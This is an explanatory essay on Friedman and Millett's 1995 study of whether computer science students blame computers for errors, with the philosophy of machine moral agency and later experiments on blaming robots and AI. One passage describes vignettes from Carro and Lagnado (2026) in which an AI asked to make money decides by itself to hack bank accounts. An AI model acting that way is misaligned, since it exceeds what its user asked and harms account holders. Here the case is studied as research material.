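# "It's the Computer's Fault": Friedman and Millett's 1995 study of computers as moral agents

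## The 1992 argument that computers cannot be moral agents

In 1995 Batya Friedman and Lynette Millett of Colby College presented *It's the Computer's Fault*, a two-page study, at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. It reported interviews with 29 male computer science undergraduates about whether computers make decisions, have intentions and deserve blame for errors. About a fifth of the students consistently blamed the computer. The study followed from a philosophical argument, published in 1992 by Friedman and the psychologist Peter Kahn, that computers cannot be moral agents. A moral agent is something that can bear moral responsibility for what it does.

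Whether computers can bear moral responsibility is a separate question from whether people treat them as if they could, since someone can sincerely blame a machine and be mistaken. Friedman and Kahn had a practical reason to settle the first question, because they thought that badly designed systems lead people to make this mistake.

### Causing harm and deserving blame

Friedman and Kahn (1992) begin *Human Agency and Responsible Computing* by asking whether a computer system bears any of the blame when it gives a patient the wrong drug. Their example is a closed-loop system that monitors a patient in intensive care and adjusts drug doses without a person approving each change. It may give the wrong drug because it checks fewer variables than a doctor at the bedside would, or because its programmers did not foresee an unusual patient.

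To answer, they compare two deaths. In one, the ground under a boulder settles slightly, and the boulder falls and kills a hiker. In the other, a person pushes the same boulder, and it kills the same hiker. That person wanted the hiker dead, believed the push would bring the boulder down, understood that such a heavy boulder would kill, and freely chose to push.

The ground and the murderer are both causally responsible for the death because each contributed to it. Only the murderer is morally responsible, meaning open to blame or praise for an outcome. A computer can likewise cause an outcome without being morally responsible for it. According to an early version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had drawn a similar distinction between causing something and having the capacity to understand norms, reason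 about them and control one's conduct accordingly.

Friedman and Kahn trace the difference between the two deaths to intentionality, by which they mean the capacity to have beliefs, desires, understandings, intentions and volition. Someone with this capacity can be blamed even for harm they didn't intend. A programmer whose careless code kills a patient, for example, could have understood the risk and chosen to test for it. However, the murderer differs from the ground in desire, belief, understanding and free choice all at once, so comparing the two cases cannot show which of these blame requires. This doesn't matter for hillsides, but a machine might have some of the four and lack the rest.

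### The premises and their defence

The argument has three premises:

1. Intentionality is a necessary condition of moral agency.
2. Human intentionality really does cause human actions.
3. A computer, "as we can conceive of it today in material and structure", cannot have intentionality.

Friedman and Kahn conclude that humans can be moral agents and computers cannot. The conclusion about computers needs only the premises about moral agency and computers. The claim that human intentions cause actions distinguishes people from machines, because if those intentions had no effect, people would be no more open to blame than machines are.

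The thermostat example comes from John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, who held that a thermostat has beliefs about whether a room is too hot or too cold and acts on them, just as a person does when taking off a sweater. Friedman and Kahn see two ways to defend equating machine and human intentionality in this way, either by lowering people to the level of computers or by raising computers to the level of people.

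The lowering version treats beliefs, feelings and the sense of free will as by-products of whatever drives behaviour, with no effect on behaviour themselves, a view philosophers call epiphenomenalism. Friedman and Kahn admit that nobody may ever disprove it. They compare it to the suggestion that you are a brain in a vat and that electrical stimulation is producing your experience of reading this page. The stimulation could also produce any evidence you offered against this. But the fact that nobody can disprove a claim is not a reason to believe it, and they give several reasons to doubt this one. People experience themselves as having beliefs and making choices. If these states did nothing, it would be hard to explain how or why they arose in our species. We would also have to give up the distinction between accidental and intended harm, and the belief that people can climb hills or read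 books if they choose. Even someone trying to understand how intentions could have no effect is acting on a desire to understand.

These reasons are not equally strong. Evolution produces many useless by-products, so the question of origins is more a puzzle for epiphenomenalists than a refutation. And a belief that we cannot live without may still be false. Friedman and Kahn claim only that, without positive evidence for epiphenomenalism, people have good reason to go on believing that their intentions cause what they do. Neither objection refutes this claim, which is enough for their argument.

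To counter the raising version, they rely on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room argument. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and an English rule book that identifies the symbols purely by shape. People outside pass in symbols, and he follows the rules to pass other symbols back. The rule book is so good that his replies look like those of a native speaker, yet he understands none of them. Searle argues that a computer running a program is in the same position, matching shapes by rule. He concludes that no computer understands anything merely by running a program, because manipulating symbols supplies only syntax, and intentionality requires meaning.

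### Objections to the argument

Friedman and Kahn rely on Searle's Chinese room argument without defending it themselves. They mention that 26 commentaries accompanied his 1980 article and say that in their view he has answered his critics well. Their premise about computers is therefore only as strong as Searle's argument, which many philosophers reject.

The main opponents are functionalists, who hold that a state is a belief because of how it arises from perception, combines with desires and leads to action, whatever material supports it. Their usual answer to Searle is that the man in the room is only one part of a system, and that any understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rules and symbols, just as it belongs to a person and not to a single neuron. Searle replied that he could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head and still understand no Chinese. Functionalists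 answer that the memorised system might understand what the man does not. The dispute remains largely unresolved, and anyone who sides with the functionalists has no reason to accept that computers as such lack intentionality.

In 1997, Daniel Dennett extended the functionalist argument to blame. According to the 2023 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, he thought many computers were already intentional systems, because we can predict and explain their behaviour by crediting them with beliefs and desires, but that they lacked the higher-order ability to have beliefs about their beliefs. He held that a machine with that ability, like the fictional HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, could bear moral responsibility. His assessment of what computers lacked applied to the machines of 1997. Language models now produce fluent text about their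 own reasoning, and researchers can investigate how far that text reflects what goes on inside them.

A different attack aims at the premise that moral agency requires intentionality. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argue for what they call "mind-less morality". They count something as an agent if it passes three tests:

- Interactivity: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
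- Autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

If an agent can also do good or evil, it is a moral agent, with or without free will or mental states. Whether something passes the tests depends on the level of abstraction, meaning which of its features the observer considers. For example, someone who sees only the results of a long tournament would call a program that learns noughts and crosses adaptive, because its strategy changes. Someone who reads the code would not, because they would see a fixed rule that updates stored numbers.

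Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility, and they do not say that such programs deserve blame. An intermediate version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes their comparison with dogs. When a search-and-rescue dog saves a life or a badly behaved dog wrecks a room, we treat the dog as the source of the act without thinking it morally responsible. We correct a dog that misbehaves, and people can similarly modify or delete a program that does harm.

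The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Floridi and Sanders widen the term "moral agent" to cover sources of good and evil. They do not claim that artificial agents can bear moral responsibility. The two sides still disagree about the practical risks. Floridi and Sanders worry that people who insist on finding a responsible human will hold somebody responsible no matter what. Their critics worry that focusing on the program that caused harm will draw attention away from the people who built it and put it to use. Deleting a program may stop it from doing the same harm again, but it does not compensate anyone or establish who allowed the program to run in the first place.

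The philosopher Deborah Johnson is among those critics, though she also finds fault with the other side. In *Computer systems*, Johnson (2006) borrows a standard list of conditions for an action from action theory. The agent has an internal mental state, that state causes an outward movement, and the movement has an effect on someone whom it can help or harm. Computers can plausibly meet every condition except the one about mental states, because the mental state has to include an "intending to act" that comes from the agent's freedom. For example, two men may have the same beliefs and desires about a woman and both have a gun within reach, but only one forms the intention and fires. Johnson argues that computers have no such intendings.

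Johnson denies, however, that this makes computers morally neutral in the way a falling rock is. Her example is a landmine that kills a child years after the war in which soldiers laid it. Nobody else is present, and nobody meant to kill that child. But a designer made the mine to explode under pressure and soldiers chose where to bury it, and these choices explain the death in a way that no human choice explains a landslide. Designer, artifact and user act together, and Johnson wants moral evaluation to cover all three. (She calls an artifact's built-in directedness its "intentionality", whereas Friedman and Kahn use the word in a sense that requires mental states.) Her account adds a case to the boulder examples, since a computer is closer to a boulder that somebody has deliberately balanced above a path than to either the settling ground or the murderer.

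### What "today" leaves open

Friedman and Kahn accept that minds might someday exist in something other than a biological brain. They deny only that the computers of their time, or any they could then conceive of, had the right material or structure. Their examples include knowledge-based systems such as MYCIN, a medical program whose rules people had written out. Developers now build most AI systems without writing the rules the systems follow. They choose a network design, a body of data and a measure of success, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network's numerical weights, often billions of them, until the outputs score well.

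A trained network is not a new "material," since it runs on digital chips, but whether it counts as a new "structure" is harder to judge. Searle's reasoning applies to any program, because the man in the Chinese room could work through a network's arithmetic by hand and would understand no more Chinese than before. Someone who accepts that reasoning would conclude that training makes no difference. A functionalist would ask, for each system, whether training has produced internal states that function as beliefs and aims. Friedman and Kahn's wording is compatible with both readings, and their argument cannot settle the matter for trained systems without further support from Searle's.

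Training also makes a system's behaviour depend less directly on what its designers wrote. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to Floridi and Sanders, considers whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its original designer is no longer responsible. Johnson had already answered no. She imagines a program that plants worms in computers across the internet and learns the most efficient way into each, until neither its designer nor its user knows precisely how it works. "Even when it learns, it learns as it was programmed to learn," she writes, and she argues that people who release a program they cannot predict are engaging in risky behaviour.

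This argument is persuasive about the designers, who chose to take the risk, but it proves less about the machine. People did not choose their genes or upbringing either, so having a capacity that others shaped cannot by itself disqualify something from being a moral agent. Johnson therefore needs her further claim about freedom, but she concedes that we have no way of knowing whether a computer's unpredictability is like a person's in the morally relevant respect. Given that concession, her conclusion that computers "can never be" autonomous moral agents is too strong.

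The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two later objections that do not depend on who wrote the rules. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue that engineering a machine's capacities undermines its autonomy. This would apply to training as much as to programming, but it invites the same comparison with upbringing. Carissa Véliz calls computers "moral zombies" because they may act like moral agents but feel nothing. A functionalist about belief could accept Véliz's point, so it defends Friedman and Kahn's conclusion better today than the Chinese room argument they chose.

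### Two ways design can mislead

Most of the 1992 paper is about design. Friedman and Kahn think that responsible computing often depends on people understanding that they are moral agents and their computers are not. They describe two ways that systems can distort this understanding. In one, a system reduces its users to mechanical roles in which they see little of the purpose of their work, and they lose their sense of being moral agents. In the other, a system seems to have intentions and desires, and people hold it partly responsible for what happens.

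Both can occur together, as in their discussion of APACHE, a computer model for determining when to withdraw life support from intensive care patients. Hospitals had not yet used it clinically. If it ran as a closed-loop system, it could compute that treatment should end and then switch off the equipment. It would look like a purposeful decision maker to the family and staff, and the doctors and nurses could distance themselves from the decision to end a person's life, or numb themselves to it.

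At least some of APACHE's developers recommended it as a consultation system, which gives advice that a doctor may reject, and wrote that computer predictions should never dictate clinical decisions. Friedman and Kahn doubt that this is enough. They imagine the system performing well for a long time, so that the staff come to trust it, its recommendations gain authority in the medical community, and acting on them becomes routine. Eventually even an experienced physician finds it hard to disagree, because challenging APACHE means challenging the profession that relies on it. The software is unchanged and a doctor still gives the order, but the computer's prediction now dictates what happens, so the consultation system has in effect become closed-loop.

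This is a thought experiment, and Friedman and Kahn report no observations of a hospital where it happened. It is still the most useful idea in the paper because it traces the danger to habit and professional pressure, which a rule requiring a human signature does not remove.

They have more evidence that people see agency in machines:

- Adults confided in DOCTOR, Joseph Weizenbaum's conversational program, as if it were a person.
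- Children whom the sociologist Sherry Turkle interviewed accused Merlin, an electronic game that played tic-tac-toe, of cheating.
- Novices who had heard that a text editor was like a secretary assumed that it could tell whether they meant their typing as text or as a command.
- In a simulated nuclear plant failure, operators expected an expert system to "know" about faults in the cooling system without being told, although they had received instruction on its limitations.

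In all four examples, people credit machines with knowledge or intent. Only the children's accusation involves blame, and Friedman and Kahn infer the step from "it knows" to "it is at fault."

Friedman and Kahn's design advice follows from the two distortions. To avoid apparent agency, they say, designers should not make an interface impersonate a human. They favour direct manipulation, in which a user throws away a file by dragging its picture to a picture of a trash can, which makes clear who is acting and on what. They accept speech input and output as long as the system does not pose as a person. To protect users' agency, they recommend consultation systems over closed-loop ones, and participatory design, which brings future users into the design process. In one project, hospital nurses helped decide which problems a new record-keeping system should solve and how. For schools, they prefer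 word processors and spreadsheets, which leave students to judge when and how to use them, to a programming tutor called GREATERP. The tutor interrupted students and forced them back to its own "correct" solution even when theirs would have worked.

Friedman and Kahn quote with approval the idea that a well-designed interface almost disappears, leaving the user free to concentrate on the task. This is in tension with the rest of their advice. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the philosopher John Ladd had warned in 1989 that when we stop noticing computer systems, we also stop considering how they affect our actions. A trash can on a screen makes it clear that the user is acting, but it doesn't show the role of the designer, whom Johnson would later insist on including.

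### The call for interviews

Friedman and Kahn close by admitting that philosophy can establish whether blaming a computer is justified but seldom explains how or why people come to do so, or what would stop them. They propose studying these questions with methods from research on moral development: interviews about hypothetical problems, observation, and interviews about what people do in their own work. Friedman and Millett interviewed people about two hypothetical scenarios, one in which a computer gives a cancer patient too much radiation and another in which a computer rejects a qualified job applicant.

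The combination of philosophical analysis, attention to technical features and research on people's moral psychology later became known as value sensitive design, a method for building human values into the design of technology. In *Value Sensitive Design*, Friedman and Hendry (2019) trace the method's roots to the 1992 paper. The term first appeared in print in a 1996 article by Friedman. In 1999, Friedman and Kahn joined the computer scientist Alan Borning at the University of Washington, where the three set up the Value Sensitive Design Lab.

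## What the 1995 interviews asked and found

When a system fails, people often blame the computer. Friedman and Millett wanted to know whether people who do this sincerely hold the machine responsible or are only using moral language figuratively. They interviewed 29 students for an hour and a half each, asking for their judgments and the reasons behind them.

The students, whose average age was 23, attended a leading research university in California. Friedman and Millett tried to interview as many women as men, but too few women were majoring in computer science there. Interviewing computer science students made the test demanding, since people who write programs should be among the least likely to mistake a program for something with a mind.

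### Two accidents, each in three versions

Besides decisions and intentions, the interviews covered the limitations of computer systems and who is to blame in the two scenarios, the radiation overdose and the rejected job applicant. In both, a computer error leads to the harm. Each scenario came in three versions:

- **No human involvement:** the system is fully automated.
- **Token involvement:** someone with little authority or expertise operates the system, such as a hospital orderly.
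- **Expert involvement:** someone with both authority and expertise oversees it, such as the attending physician.

Friedman and Millett scored blame separately for the computer system, its designer, its human operator and the organisation's administrators, so an interviewee could blame the computer without excusing everyone else.

Friedman and Millett wrote a coding manual from half of the interviews and used it to sort the answers in the other half. A second scorer independently recoded 28% of the data. The two codings agreed on 96% of the students' evaluations (such as whether the computer was to blame), 97% of the content responses and 74% of the justifications (the reasons students gave for their judgments). The lower agreement on justifications is a weakness, because the most interesting results concern them. But random sorting errors tend to make groups look more alike, and the reported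 differences are very large, so a bias shared by both scorers would be a bigger problem.

### Agreeing about the machine, disagreeing about "decision"

Of the students, 79% said that computers can make decisions and 45% said that computers can have intentions. In all, 83% said at least one of these things, and 41% said both.

The paper reports these results only as percentages, which correspond to 23, 13, 24 and 12 of the 29 students. By subtraction, 11 students thought that computers make decisions but have no intentions, one thought that they have intentions but don't make decisions, and five thought that they do neither. The difference between 11 and one is unlikely to be due to chance (Friedman and Millett report p < .006).

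The students' reasons suggest that the 79% figure does not reflect widespread confusion about computers. Whether they said yes or no, 95% of them cited determinism, saying that computers follow rules or algorithms, or lack free will. One student who said yes explained that the computer follows a strict algorithm, so "it's a decision but not an open-ended one." Another said no because the programmer had made the decisions in advance and "somebody has already told it how to proceed." These two students disagree about whether to call a fixed response to an input a decision, though they could agree on every fact about how the machine works. All 23 students who said that computers make decisions added that these differ from human ones.

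The answers about intentions are harder to interpret. Among students who denied that computers have intentions, 36% of the justifications appealed to determinism, 14% to emotions, 7% to consciousness and 7% to the soul, while the remaining 36% were unelaborated. These percentages fit a total of 14 answers, so consciousness and the soul probably came up once each. The interviewers probed the 13 students who said that computers do have intentions just as much, but all of them gave vague answers that often did little more than repeat the claim. Ten of the 13 also said that computer intentions differ from human ones. These students may have had an intuition they could not put into words, or they may have been speaking loosely and had never needed to defend the claim. Either way, their answers are weak evidence that nearly half of the students interviewed believed computers have purposes of their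 own.

### Who got the blame, and why

On average, 21% of the students blamed the computer, or about six of the 29. The rate did not differ significantly across the two scenarios or the three levels of human involvement. Friedman and Millett write that these students blamed the computer "consistently", but they do not break the figure down by student.

The reasons were very different for computers and for people:

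| | The computer | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for blaming | 96%: it took part in the events that led to harm | 80%: they fell short of a reasonable standard, for example through negligence |
| Reasons for not blaming | 97%: its agency is diminished, so it is not the sort of thing one can blame | 55%: they met the expected standard; 41%: they deferred to an authority |

When students excused a person, they said the person had deferred to an authority out of habit, because they lacked autonomy, or because the authority had more power or knowledge. They never cited diminished agency, even for the orderly, who had little authority.

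Six students blamed the computer, so at least 17 of the 23 who thought that computers make decisions did not blame it. Friedman and Millett do not report whether the six were among the 13 who attributed intentions to computers. That comparison would have most directly tested the idea, central to the 1992 paper, that people blame machines because they see intentions in them.

### Was it moral blame?

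The reasons in the table make it doubtful that the six students held the computer morally responsible. Nearly all of their reasons refer to the computer's part in the events, but something can play a part in events without being morally responsible, as when the ground settles under a boulder and a hiker is killed. When students blamed people, they usually pointed to something the person should have done better. If the six had seen the computer as a wrongdoer, they should have said similar things about it, such as that it ought to have checked the dose. At most 4% of the six students' reasons could have been of this kind.

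But there is also a good case that the six students who blamed the computer really meant blame. In the scenarios, a computer error led to the harm, so presumably all 29 students accepted that the computer caused it. About 23 still refused to blame the computer because they thought it was not the sort of thing one can blame, so to them "blame" meant more than "cause". The other six answered the same questions, and it would be odd if they alone had misunderstood the word. They may have been making a moral judgment by a cruder standard than they used for people, blaming whatever caused the harm, even by accident, as a small child might.

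The causal reading is more likely because it explains why the reasons differed so much without assuming that these students had two moral standards. The interviews cannot show which reading is correct. A version in which a worn valve caused the overdose and no computer was involved would have helped. If a fifth of the students had blamed the valve too, their blame for the computer would not have been evidence that they saw computers differently from other equipment.

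"The computer" is unlikely to have been shorthand for the people who programmed it, because the designer was a separate target. In *Source orientation in human computer interaction*, Sundar and Nass (2000) gave all participants the same interaction but told some that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. The two groups responded differently, which suggests that people do not ordinarily treat a computer as a stand-in for its programmers.

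### How much six students can show

Six people are too few to establish how common this kind of blame is. Suppose that the 29 students were a random sample from a large population in which a proportion *p* would blame the computer. By a standard method, the Wilson interval, the result is compatible with *p* at the 95% level if

|6/29 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/29).

Solving for *p* gives a range of roughly 10% to 38% for the true rate. This calculation is not in the paper, and it does not account for the sample not being random. All the students were men from one department on one campus, and people who know less about computers might blame them more often or for different reasons.

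The small number also weakens the finding that human involvement made no difference. Friedman and Millett compared the versions with McNemar's test, which counts only the people who changed their answer. Suppose six students blamed the fully automated system, and five of them stopped blaming it when a physician oversaw it, while nobody else started. The exact form of the test would give p ≈ 0.06, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and all six would have had to change their answers for the result to be significant. So the study could easily have missed a large effect.

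The wording of the scenarios also matters because each one attributes the harm to a "computer error," which already blames the computer. According to an early version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on computing and responsibility, Donald Gotterbarn argued that saying "computer error" instead of "programmer error" discourages people from seeing such errors as their own. Friedman and Millett could have tested the effect of this wording by telling half of the students that the programmers had made a mistake.

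Finally, the students were judging imaginary accidents, and what people say about an imagined machine may be a poor guide to how they judge one they have just used. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, combined studies that compare responses to machines and to people who perform equally well. In nine online studies with hypothetical interactions, participants attributed less responsibility to machines than to people, by 0.63 standard deviations. In three laboratory studies with live interactions, the gap was only 0.19 and not statistically significant. Three studies are too few to show that the gap disappears in real interactions, and the setting could explain the difference, since all the live studies were in laboratories and all the hypothetical ones were online.

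Friedman and Millett published a research note on the subject in 1997, *Reasoning About Computers as Moral Agents*, in a volume that Friedman edited. The publisher, CSLI Publications, lists it in a part called "Computers as Persons? Implications for Design," along with the 1992 paper by Friedman and Kahn. The early Stanford Encyclopedia article cites the note to support the statement that humans do attribute responsibility to computers. Some do, but about four-fifths of the students in the 1995 paper did not.

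### Would naming a responsible person help?

Friedman and Millett conclude that designers should communicate through the system that "a (human) who," not "a (computer) what," is responsible for the consequences of using it.

The interviews show that some students blame the computer, which supports only part of the reasoning behind this advice. The claim that these students are mistaken comes from the 1992 argument, and the study did not test the prediction that a better interface would correct them. Friedman and Millett did not vary any design features, and the students only discussed the systems in the scenarios.

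One of Friedman and Millett's comparisons comes close to testing the advice. In the version with expert involvement, a physician with authority over the treatment is clearly there to take responsibility, yet students did not blame the computer significantly less. With so few students this is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the advice. The students' reasons also cast doubt on it. If someone blames the computer because it took part in the events, telling them who is in charge doesn't remove that reason.

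A better argument for the advice does not depend on the interviews. A patient who has received too much radiation needs to know whom to ask about it, and a doctor or administrator named as responsible for the system has a reason to check that it works. The Stanford Encyclopedia article adds that people who look for a single culprit may stop investigating once they have blamed the computer. The students also judged designers, operators and administrators, so the 1995 data could have shown whether this happens. But the paper does not report how often students blamed each group, or whether those who blamed the computer blamed the people less.

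### The opposite advice, and how its evidence has held up

Friedman and Millett aimed this advice at researchers who wanted to make computers more sociable. They cited a 1994 paper, *Computers Are Social Actors*, by Clifford Nass, Jonathan Steuer and Ellen Tauber, as part of a growing body of research suggesting that people respond socially to computers. They accepted this finding but objected to the proposal that designers should exploit it.

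The proposal soon reached commercial software. BYTE, a computer magazine, reported in 1996 that Nass and his colleague Byron Reeves had designed a spelling checker that flagged mistakes and randomly praised users for spelling difficult words correctly. At the 1997 CHI conference, the two taught a tutorial in which designers evaluated interfaces such as Microsoft Bob and the new Office Assistant, which combined a social character with a help system.

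The best-known evidence for social responses is an experiment on politeness. People usually assess someone more kindly to their face than to a third party, and Nass and his colleagues tested whether they do the same for a computer. Students were tutored by a computer, took a test, and then read the computer's praise of its own teaching. A third of them rated its performance on the same computer, a third on an identical one in another room, and a third with pencil and paper. The computer had no face or voice and never called itself "I". Even so, students who answered on the same computer rated it higher, with an average of 5.6 against 4.5.

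*The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes similar later experiments in which people applied gender stereotypes to computers and favoured computers on their own team, even while denying that computers deserve social treatment. Nass's team measured behaviour that people did not acknowledge, whereas Friedman and Millett's 1995 interviews recorded opinions that people stated and tried to defend. Someone can be polite to a computer out of habit without thinking that it deserves blame.

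The politeness finding has not held up well. In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the two computer versions of the experiment with the original scripts and 132 participants; the original groups had only ten each. Both new groups gave an average rating of 5.7. Reeves and Nass had argued that people respond this way automatically because human brains evolved in a world where only living things behaved socially, so experience with computers should make no difference. Heyselaar concludes that the effect occurs only with new technology and fades as people get used to it.

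That conclusion is plausible but goes beyond the result. With ten people per group, the original difference may have been exaggerated or a fluke, so there may have been little effect to fade. As Heyselaar acknowledges, the new participants may also have been polite on both computers because they assumed the two were connected. Her review of earlier studies doesn't settle the matter either. She counts voice navigation in 2005, where the effect appeared, as new technology and a text chatbot in 2003, where it did not, as familiar technology, although few people were used to chatbots in 2003.

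Tests with other machines have also produced mixed results. In 2020, Leichtmann and Nitsch adapted for robots the politeness experiment from *Are People Polite to Computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999), and their data did not support their hypotheses. Schechtman et al. point out that earlier studies usually took a known result about people, replaced one person with a computer and showed that the result was similar. When they compared the two cases directly, people tried much harder to build a relationship if they believed they were talking to a person. A much larger analysis by Zhou et al. found no significant difference in how far people trust machines and humans who perform equally well, but people were less generous and helpful towards machines, by 0.65 standard deviations. This contradicts the strong claim that people treat computers just as they treat each other, though they may still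 respond to computers socially to a lesser degree.

Design affects how strong that response is. Xu et al. (2023) combined experiments on social robots and found that humanlike cues had small effects overall, but that facial features and movement had medium to large effects on trust and on the sense that a social being is present. These results give some support to Friedman and Kahn's worry about interfaces that imitate people, although the experiments did not measure blame.

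Chatbots may well bring out stronger social responses than 1990s desktop computers did. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* mentions the failed replication but expects the effect to apply to chatbots, because they are still new and give richer social cues. *The User-In-Context Framework* notes that the original experiments typically involved a single session with a computer that followed fixed rules, whereas current chatbots are personalised and retain information from earlier conversations. Heyselaar's explanation predicts that people will become less polite to chatbots as they get used to them, while Reeves and Nass's predicts that they will stay polite.

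## Later experiments on blaming robots and AI systems

Peter Kahn, who wrote the 1992 paper with Friedman, later asked people who had just lost money because of a machine whether they blamed it. In *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable for the harm it causes?* (2012), Kahn, Kanda and colleagues introduced 40 undergraduates, one at a time, to a humanlike robot called Robovie. The robot appeared to act on its own, but a hidden researcher controlled it from another room. After some small talk, each student had two minutes to find at least seven listed objects in the room to win $20. Every student found enough, but Robovie said they had found only five. According to the University of Washington, most argued with the robot, and some accused it of lying or cheating.

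In interviews afterwards, 65% of the students (26 of the 40) held Robovie morally accountable to at least some degree. They held it less accountable than they would a human, but more than they would a vending machine.

Unlike the 1995 interviews, the Robovie study included a comparison with a simpler machine, a vending machine. A vending machine that keeps someone's money also plays a part in the loss, so playing a part cannot be the only reason the students held Robovie accountable. *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots*, by Ackerman, reports that half of the students thought Robovie was conscious and only about 30% thought it had emotions. At least roughly a third of all the students must therefore have held it accountable without believing that it had emotions.

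However, Robovie's conduct may have seemed purposeful because a person had decided to deny each student the prize. Students who accused the robot of cheating were right that somebody was cheating them. They might have put less blame on a robot with a faulty camera. The students also met only Robovie, but Kahn and colleagues' *Coding Manual for the Study* (2013) lists matching interview questions about Robovie, a vending machine and a human. The students were therefore comparing a harm they had suffered with two they only imagined.

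The increase from 21% in 1995 to 65% in 2012 doesn't establish a trend, because the studies differ in too many ways. Chance probably doesn't explain the gap, since the Wilson range for the Robovie result, about 50% to 78%, lies entirely above the one for 1995. But the 1995 students heard about a computer that harmed a stranger, while the 2012 students had chatted with a robot that then denied them money. Friedman and Millett asked whether the computer was to blame, whereas Kahn and colleagues counted anyone who held the robot accountable to any degree. Friedman and Millett also studied computer science students, who may be less willing than other undergraduates to hold a machine accountable. Any of these differences could have raised the figure even if attitudes had stayed the same.

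### Reasons for blaming an AI system, and for refusing to

Only six students blamed the computer in 1995, so their reasons are weak evidence about why people blame machines. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports reasons from 1,153 people in the United States, who were given scenarios much like the 1995 ones. In the first study (209 participants), a company's AI system rejects a job applicant called Taylor. In the second and third (406 and 538 participants), a hospital's AI system decides that Taylor, who has symptoms of a serious illness, is not an urgent case. In some versions, Taylor then dies.

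Participants rated from 0 to 6 how much blame the AI, its developer and its user (the company or hospital) deserved, and explained their ratings. Lima and colleagues sorted the explanations about the AI into four categories, and one explanation could fall into several. The table covers the 993 people whose explanations they could classify. The third column shows how much more or less blame the AI received from people who gave each reason, with the other reasons held constant.

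| Reason | People | Blame on the AI | Closest reason from 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI made the decision, or is simply to blame | 417 | +1.77 | The computer took part in the events |
| A machine is not something one can blame | 174 | −1.36 | The computer's agency is diminished |
| People programmed it, or it only followed its programming | 443 | −1.02 | Computers follow rules |
| Someone should have overseen it, or the user is to blame | 194 | +0.10 (not significant) | None for computers; people fell short of a standard |

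Members of the public therefore also give the reasons found in 1995. Together with the details of the scenario, the four categories of reasons account for 44% of the variation in blame on the AI, compared with 3% for the scenario alone. But some of this relationship is circular, because someone who explains a high rating by writing "the system is to blame" has only repeated the rating.

Lima and colleagues' changes to the scenarios are better evidence. In some versions the AI gave no explanation for its decision, in others an ordinary one, and in others a discriminatory one, such as that it had rejected Taylor because she is a woman. The discriminatory explanation made participants blame the developer more and, to a lesser extent, the user. Across the three studies, it had almost no effect on how much they blamed the AI.

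This fits the reasons that students gave in 1995. In the experiment, people also blamed the humans behind a decision more when it violated a standard more flagrantly, but they blamed the machine about the same amount. That makes it more likely that much of the blame people put on machines is close to causal responsibility.

Participants who pointed to the AI's role blamed its developer slightly more than other participants did, by 0.33 points, contrary to the worry that machines shield people from blame. Ordinary explanations of the AI's decision did not change how much participants blamed anyone, although some scholars had hoped that explainable systems would help people identify the responsible humans.

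### Who chose the harmful act

Lima and colleagues also tried to change the AI's perceived autonomy, the extent to which people think a machine or person chose its own goals or means. They told some participants that the AI had learned which patients to prioritise without explicit rules from its developer. This barely changed how much control participants thought the developer had over the decision, so the study could not test how perceived autonomy affects blame. Many participants seem to share Johnson's view that a program that learns is still doing what its designers set it up to do.

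Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied autonomy more directly by changing who decides to commit a crime. In their first study, 50 participants read about a user who asks an AI system to make money. The AI hacks bank accounts, which the user never suggested. Participants blamed the AI more than the user (78.4 versus 45 on a scale from 0 to 100).

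The next study, with about 160 participants, repeated this story and added one in which the user orders the hacking and one in which the AI chooses both the goal and the means. A third study swapped the roles, so that the AI gives the instruction and the human does the hacking. The average blame was roughly as follows:

| What happened | Blame on the AI | Blame on the human |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hacking, AI does it | 47 | 87 |
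| Human asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 74 | 50 |
| AI chooses both to seek money and to hack | 73 | 49 |
| AI orders the hacking, human does it | 57 | 87 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses to hack | 25 | 94 |

The AI's blame rose from 47 to 74 when it chose the harmful means itself, although it carried out the same theft in both cases. Choosing the goal as well did not raise its blame further. The AI always received less blame than a human in the same role. It received 74 for choosing to hack, compared with 94 for the human, and 47 for hacking on someone else's orders, compared with 87 for the human. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as bound by its instructions, whereas a human can refuse a criminal order.

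In a fourth study, Carro and Lagnado added the company that developed the AI. In one version, the company had found in testing that the system could attack banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the company had skipped the tests. Participants judged the company to be a major cause of the losses in both versions. Adding the company reduced their ratings of the user, especially when the user had only asked for money, but hardly changed their ratings of the AI.

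This result gives little support to Friedman and Millett's advice to name a responsible human, since pointing to another responsible party reduced blame on the user but not on the AI. The test is imperfect, though, because the developer appears in the story as a wrongdoer rather than as a name on a screen.

People also blamed the user less when the machine was described in more detail. In a fifth study, the story described the AI as a language model that planned the theft and a separate tool that carried it out. Blame on a user who had only asked for money was 28, compared with 50 when the story described a single AI system. A company could therefore change how people judge its customers just by describing its product differently.

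### Working alongside an AI

Carro and Lagnado told participants exactly who had done what, which is often unclear after a real failure. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, studied such unclear cases in four experiments with a total of 1,801 participants. A two-member team at a bank mishandles loan applications, and nothing indicates which member made the mistake. One member is always a human worker, and the other is either a human colleague or an AI system. Participants divided responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100, where higher numbers assigned more to the worker.

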